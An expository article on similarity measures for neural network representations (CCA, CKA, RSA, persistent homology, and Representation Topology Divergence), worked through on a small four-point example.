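# Topology-based similarity measures for comparing neural network representations

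## Comparing two representations: correlation, alignment and persistent homology

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations. Topology-based similarity measures score how similar two layers are, whether from the same network or different ones, by comparing the shapes that the activations of many inputs form together. These shapes include which inputs cluster, the distance at which clusters join, and whether the inputs form loops. Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) is the central measure of this kind, and several others are derived from it.

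Topology-based measures came after several other tools for comparing representations were already standard. Neuroscientists had used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain recordings with computer models since 2008. Machine learning researchers began applying canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to the layers of deep networks in 2017 and centered kernel alignment (CKA) in 2019. Researchers use these scores to study whether two networks trained from different random starting points learn similar things, which layer of one architecture corresponds to which layer of another, and when during training a layer settles into its final state. Whether topology adds anything to the older tools depends on what each one fails to measure, so their definitions matter here.

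### From activations to paired point clouds

When a network processes a fixed set of n inputs, such as a thousand photographs, a layer with p neurons produces p numbers for each input. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in p-dimensional space, and the n points together are the layer's *representation*. It can be written as a matrix X with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. Convolutional layers, common in image models, produce a grid of numbers for each input, which researchers usually flatten into one long row, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

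A second layer gives a second matrix Y with the same n rows but q columns, where q need not equal p. The distance between point i of X and point i of Y is undefined because the two points lie in different spaces. Even when p and q are equal, the axes have no common meaning, since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. The two clouds do share their labels, because row i of X and row i of Y come from the same input. A *paired comparison* is one that uses this fact, as CCA, CKA and RSA all do.

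Distances can be computed within each cloud, but not between the two. Let wᵢⱼ be the distance between points i and j in the first representation and w̃ᵢⱼ the distance between the same two inputs in the second. The distance matrices w and w̃ are both n-by-n, whatever p and q are, and entries in the same position refer to the same pair of inputs. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) uses this notation and requires only that the matrices be symmetric and nonnegative with zeros on the diagonal, so cosine dissimilarity could be used instead of Euclidean distance. Distances below are Euclidean.

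A very small example will do for most of what follows. Take four inputs and two layers of a single neuron each, so that both clouds lie on a line. In the first representation the inputs 1 to 4 sit at X = (0, 1, 10, 11), and in the second at Y = (0, 4, 7, 11). The distance matrices are these:

| w | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
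| 4 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

| w̃ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The points in X and Y have the same order along the line and the same end points. But X consists of two tight pairs with a wide gap between them, while Y is spread almost evenly.

### What should count as the same?

Two representations can differ in every number and still be equivalent for any practical purpose. If one reorders the neurons of a layer and reorders the next layer's weights to match, the matrix X changes but the network's behaviour does not. The difficulty is deciding which changes a similarity measure should ignore. Klabunde and colleagues formalise this by choosing a group of transformations that count as harmless and requiring the measure to be *invariant* to exactly those, meaning that its score stays the same when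 any of them is applied to either representation. Their survey lists six such groups, ranging from reordering the neurons, through rotations and uniform rescaling, to arbitrary invertible linear maps combined with shifts. The right choice depends on the representation. A rotation seems harmless for an ordinary hidden layer, but some word embeddings have axes that run from "dark" to "bright", and a rotation would destroy their meaning.

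Most of the disagreement has been about invertible linear maps, which can stretch or squeeze the cloud by any factor in different directions without flattening it. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, wanted a measure that ignores these maps. The argument is that the next layer begins by multiplying the activations X by a weight matrix W, so replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for some invertible matrix A, leaves the product and every later computation unchanged.

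Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, accepted the algebra but rejected the conclusion because such maps affect training. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, so the scale of a direction affects what the network learns. They also found that networks trained from different random initializations develop similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variance), and hence similar distances between inputs. A measure that ignores scale misses this similarity, since it gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their large components as to two that agree only in their small ones.

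A measure's invariance can reveal differences between networks as well as hide them. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and five more on the same photographs with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. By a CCA-based distance, the later layers of the networks trained on true labels were more similar to one another than those of the memorizing networks were. Cosine and Euclidean distances did not show this difference. Morcos and colleagues' explanation was that each network had learned a different linear transform of a similar solution, and CCA is invariant to such transforms.

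Such a dispute seems hard to settle in general. Kornblith and colleagues themselves called measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem", since it is unclear which aspects of a representation a score should reflect. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) argues that no external standard defines a good similarity score, so researchers are left to check measures against other measures. It adds that the choice of inputs and how to group them can also change the conclusion. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) treats similarity as inherently multidimensional, with each measure capturing only one of several notions of correspondence.

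Whether large models appear to converge can depend on whether we compare relations among inputs or exact distances. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested vision and language models and found that, as models grow, they converge on which inputs are related to which, but far less on the exact distances between them. As the researchers required distances to match more strictly, alignment weakened and grew less with model size.

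### CCA and its two variants

CCA starts from the columns of the matrix. Raghu and colleagues describe a neuron as a vector of its n responses, one per input, and a layer as the subspace its neurons span. Two layers are similar in this sense if their subspaces nearly coincide.

Subtract from each column its mean, so that X and Y are centered, as they are from here on. CCA looks for a linear combination Xa₁ of the first layer's neurons and a linear combination Yb₁ of the second layer's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation ρ₁. It then looks for the next best pair, subject to the condition that the new combinations be uncorrelated with the earlier ones on their own side:

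ρᵢ = max corr(Xaᵢ, Ybᵢ), with Xaᵢ ⊥ Xaⱼ and Ybᵢ ⊥ Ybⱼ for all j < i.

There are as many of these correlations as there are neurons in the smaller layer, and the similarity score is usually their mean,

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ) / k, with k = min(p, q).

Some authors average the squares instead. Morcos and colleagues describe how to compute the ρᵢ without searching for the combinations one by one. Each representation is multiplied by the inverse square root of its own covariance matrix, and the ρᵢ are the singular values of the cross-covariance between the two results. The multiplication gives each cloud the same variance in every direction, which removes any stretching from a linear map. CCA is therefore invariant to every invertible linear map, and the centering makes it invariant to shifts.

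In the four-point example, each representation has only one neuron, so there are no neurons to combine and the canonical correlation is the ordinary correlation. Both means are 5.5. The centered values are (−5.5, −4.5, 4.5, 5.5) and (−5.5, −1.5, 1.5, 5.5), the sum of their products is 74, and their sums of squares are 101 and 65. The score is 74/√(101 × 65) = 0.91.

Kornblith and colleagues state the drawback of this invariance as a theorem. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation of full rank, because some invertible linear map carries each of them onto any other. A similar problem arises with only four inputs if both layers have three neurons and the four points are in general position in each. After centering, each layer spans the whole three-dimensional space of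 vectors with mean zero, so the two subspaces are identical and every canonical correlation is 1, wherever the points lie. Real layers often have thousands of neurons, so a comparison based on a few thousand inputs is close to this situation.

A related weakness is that the mean counts every direction equally, including directions in which the activations hardly vary. Raghu and colleagues regarded most of these as noise. When they projected the output of a 512-neuron layer onto just 25 well-chosen directions, the network kept nearly all of its accuracy. Their variant, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), therefore begins by reducing each representation to its leading principal components, usually enough of them to explain 99 percent of the variance. If X′ and Y′ are the reduced representations, then

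SVCCA(X, Y) = CCA(X′, Y′).

SVCCA loses its full invariance because of the reduction. Rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling do not change which principal components are kept, but a general linear map may enlarge a direction that was negligible, and the truncation would then keep a different subspace, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) also notes. SVCCA is unchanged by such a map only if the retained subspace stays the same.

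Morcos and colleagues kept all the directions and weighted them. They had noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer during training and the same layer at the end go on changing long after the network's performance has stopped improving, which suggested that the corresponding directions do no useful work. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the original activations. Let hᵢ be the combination Xaᵢ scaled to length one, and let xⱼ be the column of X that belongs to neuron j. Then

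PWCCA(X, Y) = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two representations can change the score. The invariances also differ between X and Y for this reason. An invertible linear map of Y changes neither the ρᵢ nor the weights, so the score stays the same. A rotation of X preserves the ρᵢ but can change the weights, because a sum of absolute values depends on the axes. Klabunde and colleagues also list PWCCA as sensitive to the order of the neurons. This seems to be a mistake, because the sum over j includes every neuron of X and doesn't depend on their order.

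With one neuron per layer, there is only one direction for SVCCA to keep or PWCCA to weight, so both give 0.91 for the four points, the same as CCA.

### CKA and RSA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed to start from the rows. For centered X, the n-by-n matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs, which is a table of similarities according to the first layer, and YYᵀ is the corresponding table for the second. One can read each table as a single long vector and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. That cosine is *linear CKA*. A short piece of algebra turns it into a formula in terms of neurons,

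CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. The name comes from a more general version in which a kernel, meaning some other function for the similarity of two inputs, takes the place of the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues found that a Gaussian kernel gave similar results in most of their experiments, and the linear version has become the usual one.

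For the four points, the three matrices in the formula are again the single numbers 74, 101 and 65, so CKA is 74²/(101 × 65) = 0.83. When both layers have one neuron, linear CKA is the square of the correlation.

A rotation of either cloud changes no dot product, and a uniform rescaling cancels between numerator and denominator. Stretching one direction more than another does change the score. How it does so becomes visible when one writes both measures in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the unit vectors of length n that give the inputs' positions along the principal components of X and Y, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be the variances that these components carry, up to a constant factor. The mean of the squared canonical correlations is then

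(1/k) Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩²,

and linear CKA is

Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²).

CCA and CKA both add up the overlaps between the components of the two layers. CCA weights every overlap equally, while CKA weights each one by the variance of the two components. A pair of components that carries most of the variance can therefore largely determine the CKA score. This is appropriate when the large components matter most, but it can hide important differences in the small ones.

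Kornblith and colleagues supported CKA with a sanity check. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for mean CCA, 9.9 percent for SVCCA and 11.1 percent for PWCCA. This gap partly explains why later work so often uses CKA as the main baseline. But the check is only one kind of evidence, and it assumes that layers at equal depth should be the most alike. On Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, all the measures achieved nontrivial accuracy.

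RSA also compares two n-by-n tables, but tables of distances, and in its common form it retains only their order. The method comes from neuroscience, where the units of a computer model have no known counterparts among the recorded neurons or the voxels of a brain scan. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed to sidestep the matching of units by computing a matrix of dissimilarities on each side and comparing the matrices. Each matrix holds n(n−1)/2 distinct entries. With Euclidean distances and Spearman's rank correlation the score is

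RSA(X, Y) = corr(ranks of the wᵢⱼ, ranks of the w̃ᵢⱼ), over all pairs i < j,

where tied entries share the average of their ranks. The result lies between −1 and 1. The four points have six pairs. In the order 12, 13, 14, 23, 24, 34, their distances have the ranks (1.5, 4.5, 6, 3, 4.5, 1.5) in X and (2.5, 4.5, 6, 1, 4.5, 2.5) in Y, and the correlation of the two lists is 0.82.

Rotations, reflections and shifts preserve Euclidean distances, so this form of RSA is invariant to them. Uniform rescaling multiplies all the distances by the same number and so preserves their ranks, as *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains. Any distortion that preserves the order of the distances leaves the RSA score unchanged. But RSA is a family of methods, and its invariances depend on the measures chosen. The original work measured dissimilarity by the correlation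 between two activity patterns, and rotating the axes can change that correlation.

The table gathers the invariances, on the assumption that one centers the columns first wherever the method calls for it.

| Measure | Reordering neurons | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Shift | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
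| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged only if the same subspace survives truncation |
| PWCCA | unchanged | unchanged for Y only | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged for Y only |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| RSA (Euclidean, rank correlation) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |

### Clusters, loops and barcodes

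Topological measures also begin with the distance matrix, but they use it to study the shape formed by joining all pairs of inputs closer than some threshold, and how that shape changes as the threshold grows. The mathematics for this is persistent homology, which *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) identifies as the most widely used topological tool in the study of neural networks.

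The construction uses the matrix w and a threshold t. At t = 0 there are n separate points. As t increases, an edge appears between i and j as soon as t reaches wᵢⱼ. When three points are all joined to each other, the triangle between them is filled in. Four such points form a solid tetrahedron, and the same rule applies to larger groups. The shape at threshold t contains every group of inputs whose largest mutual distance is at most t. Nothing disappears as t grows, so the shapes form a nested family, called the *Vietoris–Rips filtration*. Once t reaches the largest distance in w, the shape is one solid block.

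Homology counts the features of such a shape in each dimension. In dimension 0, it counts connected pieces, called *clusters* here. Two inputs belong to the same cluster if a path of edges connects them, so a long thin chain of inputs is one cluster, however far apart its ends are.

In dimension 1, homology counts loops. A set of edges is a cycle if every point meets an even number of them. The outline of a filled triangle is a cycle, but it encloses no hole because the triangle is filled. The same holds for any cycle assembled from the outlines of filled triangles, where an edge that occurs twice cancels out. Homology treats all these cycles as zero, and treats two cycles as equal if they differ only by such outlines. The number of loops is the number of independent cycles that remain. Dimension 2 works the same way, with closed surfaces made of triangles and the hollow spaces, or voids,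 inside them.

For example, four inputs at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 produce a loop. At t = 1 the four sides appear and form a cycle with no triangle to fill it. At t = √2 ≈ 1.41 the two diagonals appear, the triangles fill in, and the loop disappears. The loop's *birth* is 1 and its *death* is √2, so its interval runs from 1 to √2. A *barcode* is the list of these intervals for all features of a given dimension. Long intervals correspond to features that persist over a wide range of thresholds. Short ones often reflect small irregularities in the positions of the points.

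A barcode depends only on the distances between points in the representation, so rotations, reflections and shifts leave it unchanged, and multiplying all the activations by a factor stretches every interval by that factor. The intervals show the thresholds at which clusters merged, but not which inputs were in those clusters. This matters little when summarizing a single representation, but a paired comparison loses the information about which points in the two clouds come from the same input.

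### Merge thresholds and the minimum spanning tree

In dimension 0, each of the n inputs is its own cluster at threshold 0, so the barcode has n intervals that all start at 0, as *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) proves. Each time two clusters join, one interval ends. After n − 1 mergers a single cluster is left, and its interval never ends. The n − 1 thresholds at which the other intervals end are the *merge thresholds* of the representation.

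These are exactly the edge lengths of the *minimum spanning tree* (MST), the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. This follows from Kruskal's algorithm, a classical procedure for building the tree. The algorithm goes through all pairs of inputs from the shortest distance to the longest. It adds a pair's edge if the two inputs lie in different clusters and skips the pair if a path already connects them. You et al. observe that the condition for adding an edge is the same as that for a merger in the filtration. An edge ends an interval in dimension 0 precisely when it joins two clusters that were separate until then, and filled triangles don't affect which inputs are connected.

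An exchange argument shows that the procedure produces the shortest spanning tree. When the procedure accepts an edge out of a cluster, that edge is the shortest one connecting the cluster to the rest of the inputs, because every shorter pair has already been processed. If a spanning tree lacks this edge, adding it creates a cycle that must also leave the cluster by another edge, which is at least as long. Removing that other edge gives a spanning tree that is at most as long as the original and usually shorter. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) uses this argument and cautions that some authors index the filtration by the radius of a ball around each point, so their merge thresholds are half the edge lengths. If several pairs have equal distances, there may be more than one minimum spanning tree, but all of them have the same list of edge lengths. *Persistence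 landscape velocity* (2026) notes that these lengths are also the values at which single-linkage hierarchical clustering merges its groups.

The equivalence matters in practice because trees are quick to compute. A thousand inputs have 499,500 pairwise distances, and 999 of them determine the whole barcode in dimension 0. There is no such shortcut for loops, because finding them requires tracking which triangles fill in and when, and a thousand inputs form more than 166 million triangles.

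In X, the closest pairs are 1–2 and 3–4, both at distance 1, followed by 2–3 at distance 9. These three edges connect all four points, so they form the tree, and their lengths give the barcode's merge thresholds of 1, 1 and 9. In Y, the closest pair is 2–3, at distance 3, followed by 1–2 and 3–4, both at distance 4, so the merge thresholds are 3, 4 and 4. Neither representation has loops, because points on a line never produce them.

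The two trees have the same three edges and the same total length, 11, which is the distance from one end of the line to the other. You et al. propose a measure, H₀ skeleton overlap, that gives the share of tree edges common to two representations, regardless of their length. For these points it would be 1, a perfect match. The trees differ in their edge lengths and in the order in which clusters merge. X joins its two outer pairs first and bridges the middle last, while Y begins with the middle. Between thresholds 1 and 9, X has exactly two clusters, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, whereas Y goes from three clusters to one at threshold 4 and never has two.

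## Comparing shapes without matching the inputs

The merge thresholds of X are 1, 1 and 9, and those of Y are 3, 4 and 4. Such a difference can be scored by computing a barcode for each representation separately and measuring the distance between the two barcodes. This calculation does not use the matching between row i of X and row i of Y, so it also works for clouds that come from different inputs or contain different numbers of points. Several measures older than RTD use this approach.

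### Distances between barcodes

Two barcodes may contain different numbers of intervals, and nothing determines which intervals correspond. The standard distances consider every possible pairing and use the one with the smallest overall mismatch. The mismatch between an interval from b to d and one from b′ to d′ is the larger of |b − b′| and |d − d′|. An interval may also stay unpaired, with a mismatch of half its length, which is how far each end must move for the interval to shrink to nothing.

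The *bottleneck distance* counts only the most expensive item in a pairing φ, while the *p-Wasserstein distance* adds up all of them:

d_B = min over φ of max cost(I, φ(I))

W_p = (min over φ of Σ cost(I, φ(I))ᵖ)^(1/p)

The Wasserstein form is also used outside machine learning. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022), a case study of a bridge, uses it to compare data sets by their barcodes.

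In dimension 0, the bottleneck distance between X and Y is 4.5, which comes from leaving the interval of length 9 in X unpaired. Pairing it with the nearest interval in Y, which has length 4, would give a distance of 5. Every other interval contributes less than 4.5. The 1-Wasserstein distance is 9.5. The pairing with the smallest total does match 9 with 4, which adds 5, and 1 with 3, which adds 2. It leaves the remaining 1 and 4 unpaired, which adds 0.5 and 2.

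A single interval thus determines the bottleneck distance. Small shifts in the positions of the points change it only slightly, but adding a point can change it a lot, as Świder (2024) warns in *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*. The square from the previous section has a loop from threshold 1 to 1.41. A fifth input at the centre would already be joined to all four corners when the sides appear at threshold 1, so four triangles would fill in at once and the loop would never form.

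Many learning methods need a vector of fixed length, so they cannot take a barcode as input. *The Density of Cross-Persistence Diagrams and Its Applications* (Mironenko, Burnaev and Barannikov, 2026) describes a broad class of summaries that apply a function f to each interval and add up the results, Σ f(b, d). The simplest choice, f = d − b, gives the total length of the barcode. A *persistence image*, which Adams and colleagues introduced in 2017, places a small blurred spot on a grid of pixels for each interval, at a position given by the interval's birth and length. Two images on the same grid can be compared pixel by pixel, without searching for a way to pair the intervals.

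### Geometry Score

*Geometry Score* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2018) evaluates generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce artificial images that resemble a set of real ones. Generated images have no counterparts among the real ones, so the two sets can't be compared pair by pair. The paper instead compares the number of loops in the point clouds that the two sets form.

Large clouds contain too many triangles for a full Vietoris–Rips filtration. Khrulkov and Oseledets therefore draw 64 points at random, called landmarks, and build shapes from these alone. The rest of the data decides which landmarks to join. A group of landmarks forms an edge or a triangle if some data point w, its witness, is closer to all of them than to any other landmark, up to a tolerance α:

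d(w, l)² ≤ d(w, l′)² + α, for every landmark l in the group and every l′ outside it.

As α grows from 0 to a maximum α_max, more groups qualify, and the growing shapes yield a barcode. The *relative living time* of i loops is the share of the range from 0 to α_max over which the shape has exactly i loops. Since the result depends on the landmarks, the procedure repeats the draw 10,000 times and averages. The averages for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on add up to 1, so one can read them as a probability distribution over the number of loops. If m₁(i) and m₂(i) are these averages for the two clouds, then

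Geometry Score = Σᵢ (m₁(i) − m₂(i))², for i from 0 to 99.

A score of 0 means that the two distributions match. The score counts only loops, so it does not measure a difference in clusters alone, like the one between X and Y.

Khrulkov and Oseledets tested the Geometry Score on photographs of celebrities. They trained an ordinary generator and one deliberately weakened so that its images showed very little variety, a failure known as mode collapse. During training, the score fell quickly for the ordinary generator and stayed high for the weakened one. The Inception Score, a common quality measure based on a pretrained image classifier, did not show this pattern. But they recommended using their score alongside other measures, because adding a constant to every pixel can change how an image looks without changing the topology.

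The sampling is slow. One round took about 0.9 seconds on a laptop for a single class of handwritten digits, so the default 10,000 rounds would take about two and a half hours. *GeomCA* (2021) avoids repeated sampling by using all the points at one fixed threshold, but it therefore doesn't show how the shape changes across scales. The published formula for Geometry Score also has a small inconsistency in its units. It compares α with squared distances but makes α_max proportional to an unsquared distance. Taken literally, it gives different living times when all activations double, although Klabunde and colleagues list Geometry Score as invariant to uniform rescaling.

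### IMD

*The Shape of Data* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues, 2019) introduces the multi-scale intrinsic distance (IMD), which describes a point cloud by how heat would spread through it. Klabunde and colleagues also class IMD as topological, though it uses no barcode.

The method first joins each input to its five nearest neighbours, which gives a graph with adjacency matrix A. Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each input's number of edges. The normalized Laplacian of the graph is I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), and its eigenvalues λᵢ determine the *heat trace*

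h(t) = Σᵢ e^(−tλᵢ).

Roughly speaking, this is the amount of heat still at its starting point after time t, added up over all starting points. At short times it depends on each input's immediate surroundings. At long times it reflects larger structures, and in the limit it equals the number of disconnected pieces of the graph. The distance between two clouds is the largest weighted gap between their heat traces:

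IMD(X, Y) = max over t of e^(−2(t + 1/t)) · |h_X(t) − h_Y(t)|.

The weight peaks at t = 1 and is negligible below 0.1 and above 10, so structure at medium scales matters most.

The formula gives a lower bound on a form of the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is found by searching over all ways of assigning the points of one cloud to those of the other. That search usually takes too much computation, whereas the heat traces can be estimated in nearly linear time with random vectors. The formula loses detail, however, because the graph retains which inputs are neighbours but not how far apart they are, and because different graphs can have the same eigenvalues.

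Tsitsulin and colleagues followed the last layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network, as it trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes). They used IMD to compare it with the final layers of two trained networks, a VGG-16 with 512 neurons in that layer and a ResNet-20 with 64 neurons and about a fiftieth of the parameters. The layer moved closer to both during training, and they suggested that the two architectures end up with similar structures. This may be right, but IMD doesn't use information about which image produced which point, so it can't show that the two networks group the same images together.

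### Manifold Topology Divergence

Barcodes also don't record where a feature lies. *Scalar Function Topology Divergence* (Burnaev, Barannikov and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a general shortcoming of Wasserstein comparisons. If a generator produces a cluster of the right shape in the wrong place, the barcodes can be identical.

Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues, in *Manifold Topology Divergence* (2021), handled this by putting both clouds, P and Q, into one filtration. They compute distances between all pairs of points in the union, then set every distance within Q to zero. Q is then connected and has no holes from the start of the filtration, so the barcode of the union, which they call the Cross-Barcode(P, Q), records only how P attaches to Q. The divergence is the total length of the barcode's intervals in a chosen dimension, usually dimension 1.

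Dimension 0 is easier to follow by hand. Suppose the real data are P = (0, 1, 10, 11) and a generator has produced only Q = (0, 1). The points 0 and 1 of P coincide with points of Q and join the block at once. The points 10 and 11 join each other at threshold 1, and the pair joins the block at threshold 9. The total length is 10, all of it from the points the generator missed. With the roles reversed, every generated point lies on a real one and the total is 0. The divergence is therefore asymmetric, and comparing its two directions distinguishes missing data from spurious data.

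Mironenko and colleagues used the divergence to decide which class a sample of images came from. For each class, they compared many random subsamples with the class itself and with the others, and checked how much the distributions of scores overlapped. The distributions barely overlapped for handwritten digits, but about 40 percent of class pairs were hard to separate on CIFAR-10 and COIL-20, a set of object photographs. Adding noise to one of the two clouds made the separation clearer. *CodeTD* (2026) applies the divergence to graphs of a language model's attention weights to detect errors in generated code. These weights represent how strongly the model relates the tokens of a text to one another.

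In all these cases, the distance between a point of P and a point of Q is meaningful. *Topology-Aware CLIP Few-Shot Learning* (2025) states this requirement as both clouds lying in the same space. Images of equal size and the nodes of a single graph satisfy it, but two hidden layers generally do not. RTD instead requires both clouds to come from the same inputs.

### Barcodes across layers and architectures

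Separate barcodes have no such difficulty with hidden layers, and two studies used them to compare layers throughout deep image classifiers.

In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. A convolutional layer produces a vector of activations at each position in an image. They kept the longest of these vectors for each of 1,000 test images, giving a cloud of 1,000 points for each layer. They compared the clouds' barcodes using the *sliced Wasserstein distance*, a faster variant that projects the intervals onto lines at many angles and combines the one-dimensional distances.

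The distances between layers formed a grid pattern, similar to the one Kornblith and colleagues found with CKA and attributed to the shortcut connections in residual networks. Purvine and colleagues then trained 100 networks from different random initializations. For each layer of one network, they correlated its distances to the layers of that network with its distances to the corresponding layers of another network. The average correlation was about 0.91, so the initialization had little effect on the distances.

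That stability may mean that the networks form similar shapes, or that the barcodes are too coarse to show how they differ. A further test gives some support to the second explanation. Purvine and colleagues used a procedure that Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed in 2021. They removed principal components from a layer and checked when its distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two initializations. How many they could remove before this happened depended heavily on the layer's depth. They concluded that the measure fails this test of sensitivity, as CKA does, and suspected that keeping one vector per image was part of the cause.

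Świder's thesis covers four architectures: VGG19, ResNet18, ResNet50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies the Transformer design to images. Świder computed a separate barcode for each class of CIFAR-100, from up to 500 training images, and compared the barcodes by bottleneck distance. The number of images sometimes affected the results more than whether the network had seen them in training. With 100 images per class, training and test images gave almost identical results, but 100 and 500 training images often did not.

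The barcodes did reveal some effects of training. Świder took a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. In the early layers, the barcodes of the pretrained and fine-tuned versions clustered together, apart from those of a network with random weights. From the middle layers onward, the two versions separated, and the ViT behaved similarly. In both ResNets, the number of loops grew towards the end. In the ViT, it rose to about 500 per class in the middle blocks and fell to about 300 in the last one examined. These patterns differ from the steady simplification with depth that Naitzat and colleagues reported for smaller networks in 2020. Świder fine-tuned the ViT from pretrained weights but trained the other networks from scratch, so the differences between the ViT and the ResNets may not be due to architecture alone.

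The barcodes were much less informative about the classes. In the fourth convolutional layer of VGG19, the average bottleneck distance for loops was 0.03 over all pairs of barcodes and 0.023 between two sets of images from the same class. In the sixteenth, the averages were 0.05 and 0.048. The shape of a single class's cloud in this late layer hardly indicates its class, even though classifiers normally separate classes best in late layers.

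### Exchanging two inputs

These measures do not capture which inputs are grouped together. A third representation, Z = (0, 10, 1, 11), is X = (0, 1, 10, 11) with inputs 2 and 3 exchanged. If the four inputs are photographs of a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a cat indoors and a cat outdoors, in that order, then X groups them by species and Z by setting. But both representations have two pairs of points 1 apart, with a gap of 9 between the pairs, so their merge thresholds are 1, 1 and 9, and their barcodes are identical.

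| Measure | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck distance, dimension 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| CCA | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| CKA | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| RSA | 0.82 | −0.09 |

The centered products of X and Z add up to 20 and each sum of squares is 101, so their CKA is 20²/101² ≈ 0.04. X is close to Y and almost unrelated to Z under the paired measures. The bottleneck distance reverses this order, with X and Z at distance zero.

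The barcodes of X and Z are identical, so no distance between barcodes can distinguish X from Z, and neither can Wasserstein distances or persistence images. In larger clouds, exchanging inputs only relabels the nodes of IMD's neighbour graph, and Geometry Score still draws its landmarks from the same set of positions. Even Manifold Topology Divergence is zero for X and Z if they are placed on the same line. RTD does separate them because it uses the pairing between inputs.

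When hidden layers process the same images, ignoring which point came from which image is a serious loss. But some comparisons have no matching between points. Tsitsulin and colleagues compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, for 16 languages with different vocabularies and no dictionary to link them. IMD placed related languages close together, such as the Slavic and the Romance languages. CKA and RSA could not be computed for these embeddings because they need matched rows. Real and generated images also lack matched rows, as do the representations of two networks tested on different data.

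*Persistent Extensions and Analogous Bars* (Yoon, Ghrist and Giusti, 2022) introduced a method for identifying which loops in one point cloud correspond to which loops in another. Instead of a one-to-one matching of points, it needs only a table of dissimilarities between the points of one cloud and those of the other. Two hidden layers come with matched inputs but not with such a table.

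## Representation Topology Divergence

Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Topology Divergence*, showed that the distance matrices w and w̃ are enough for a topological comparison that keeps track of individual inputs. Their measure, RTD, combines both matrices into a minimum graph and records the clusters and loops in which each representation differs from that graph, rather than comparing the two representations directly.

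### The minimum graph

Distances in one layer may be a hundred times larger than in another for reasons unrelated to shape. The first step therefore divides each distance matrix by its own 0.9 quantile, the value that 90 percent of its distances do not exceed. Multiplying all activations of a layer by a constant then has no effect on the result. The rest of the method depends only on distances, so RTD with Euclidean distances has the same invariances as linear CKA. The worked examples below skip the division because X = (0, 1, 10, 11), Y = (0, 4, 7, 11) and Z = (0, 10, 1, 11) all span a distance of 11.

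The second step takes the smaller of the two distances for every pair of inputs,

mᵢⱼ = min(wᵢⱼ, w̃ᵢⱼ).

The *minimum graph* has the inputs as its nodes and these numbers as its edge weights. For X and Y they are:

| min(w, w̃) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The short distances 1–2 and 3–4 come from X, and the short distance 2–3 comes from Y. At threshold t, the minimum graph joins two inputs if they lie within t of each other in at least one representation.

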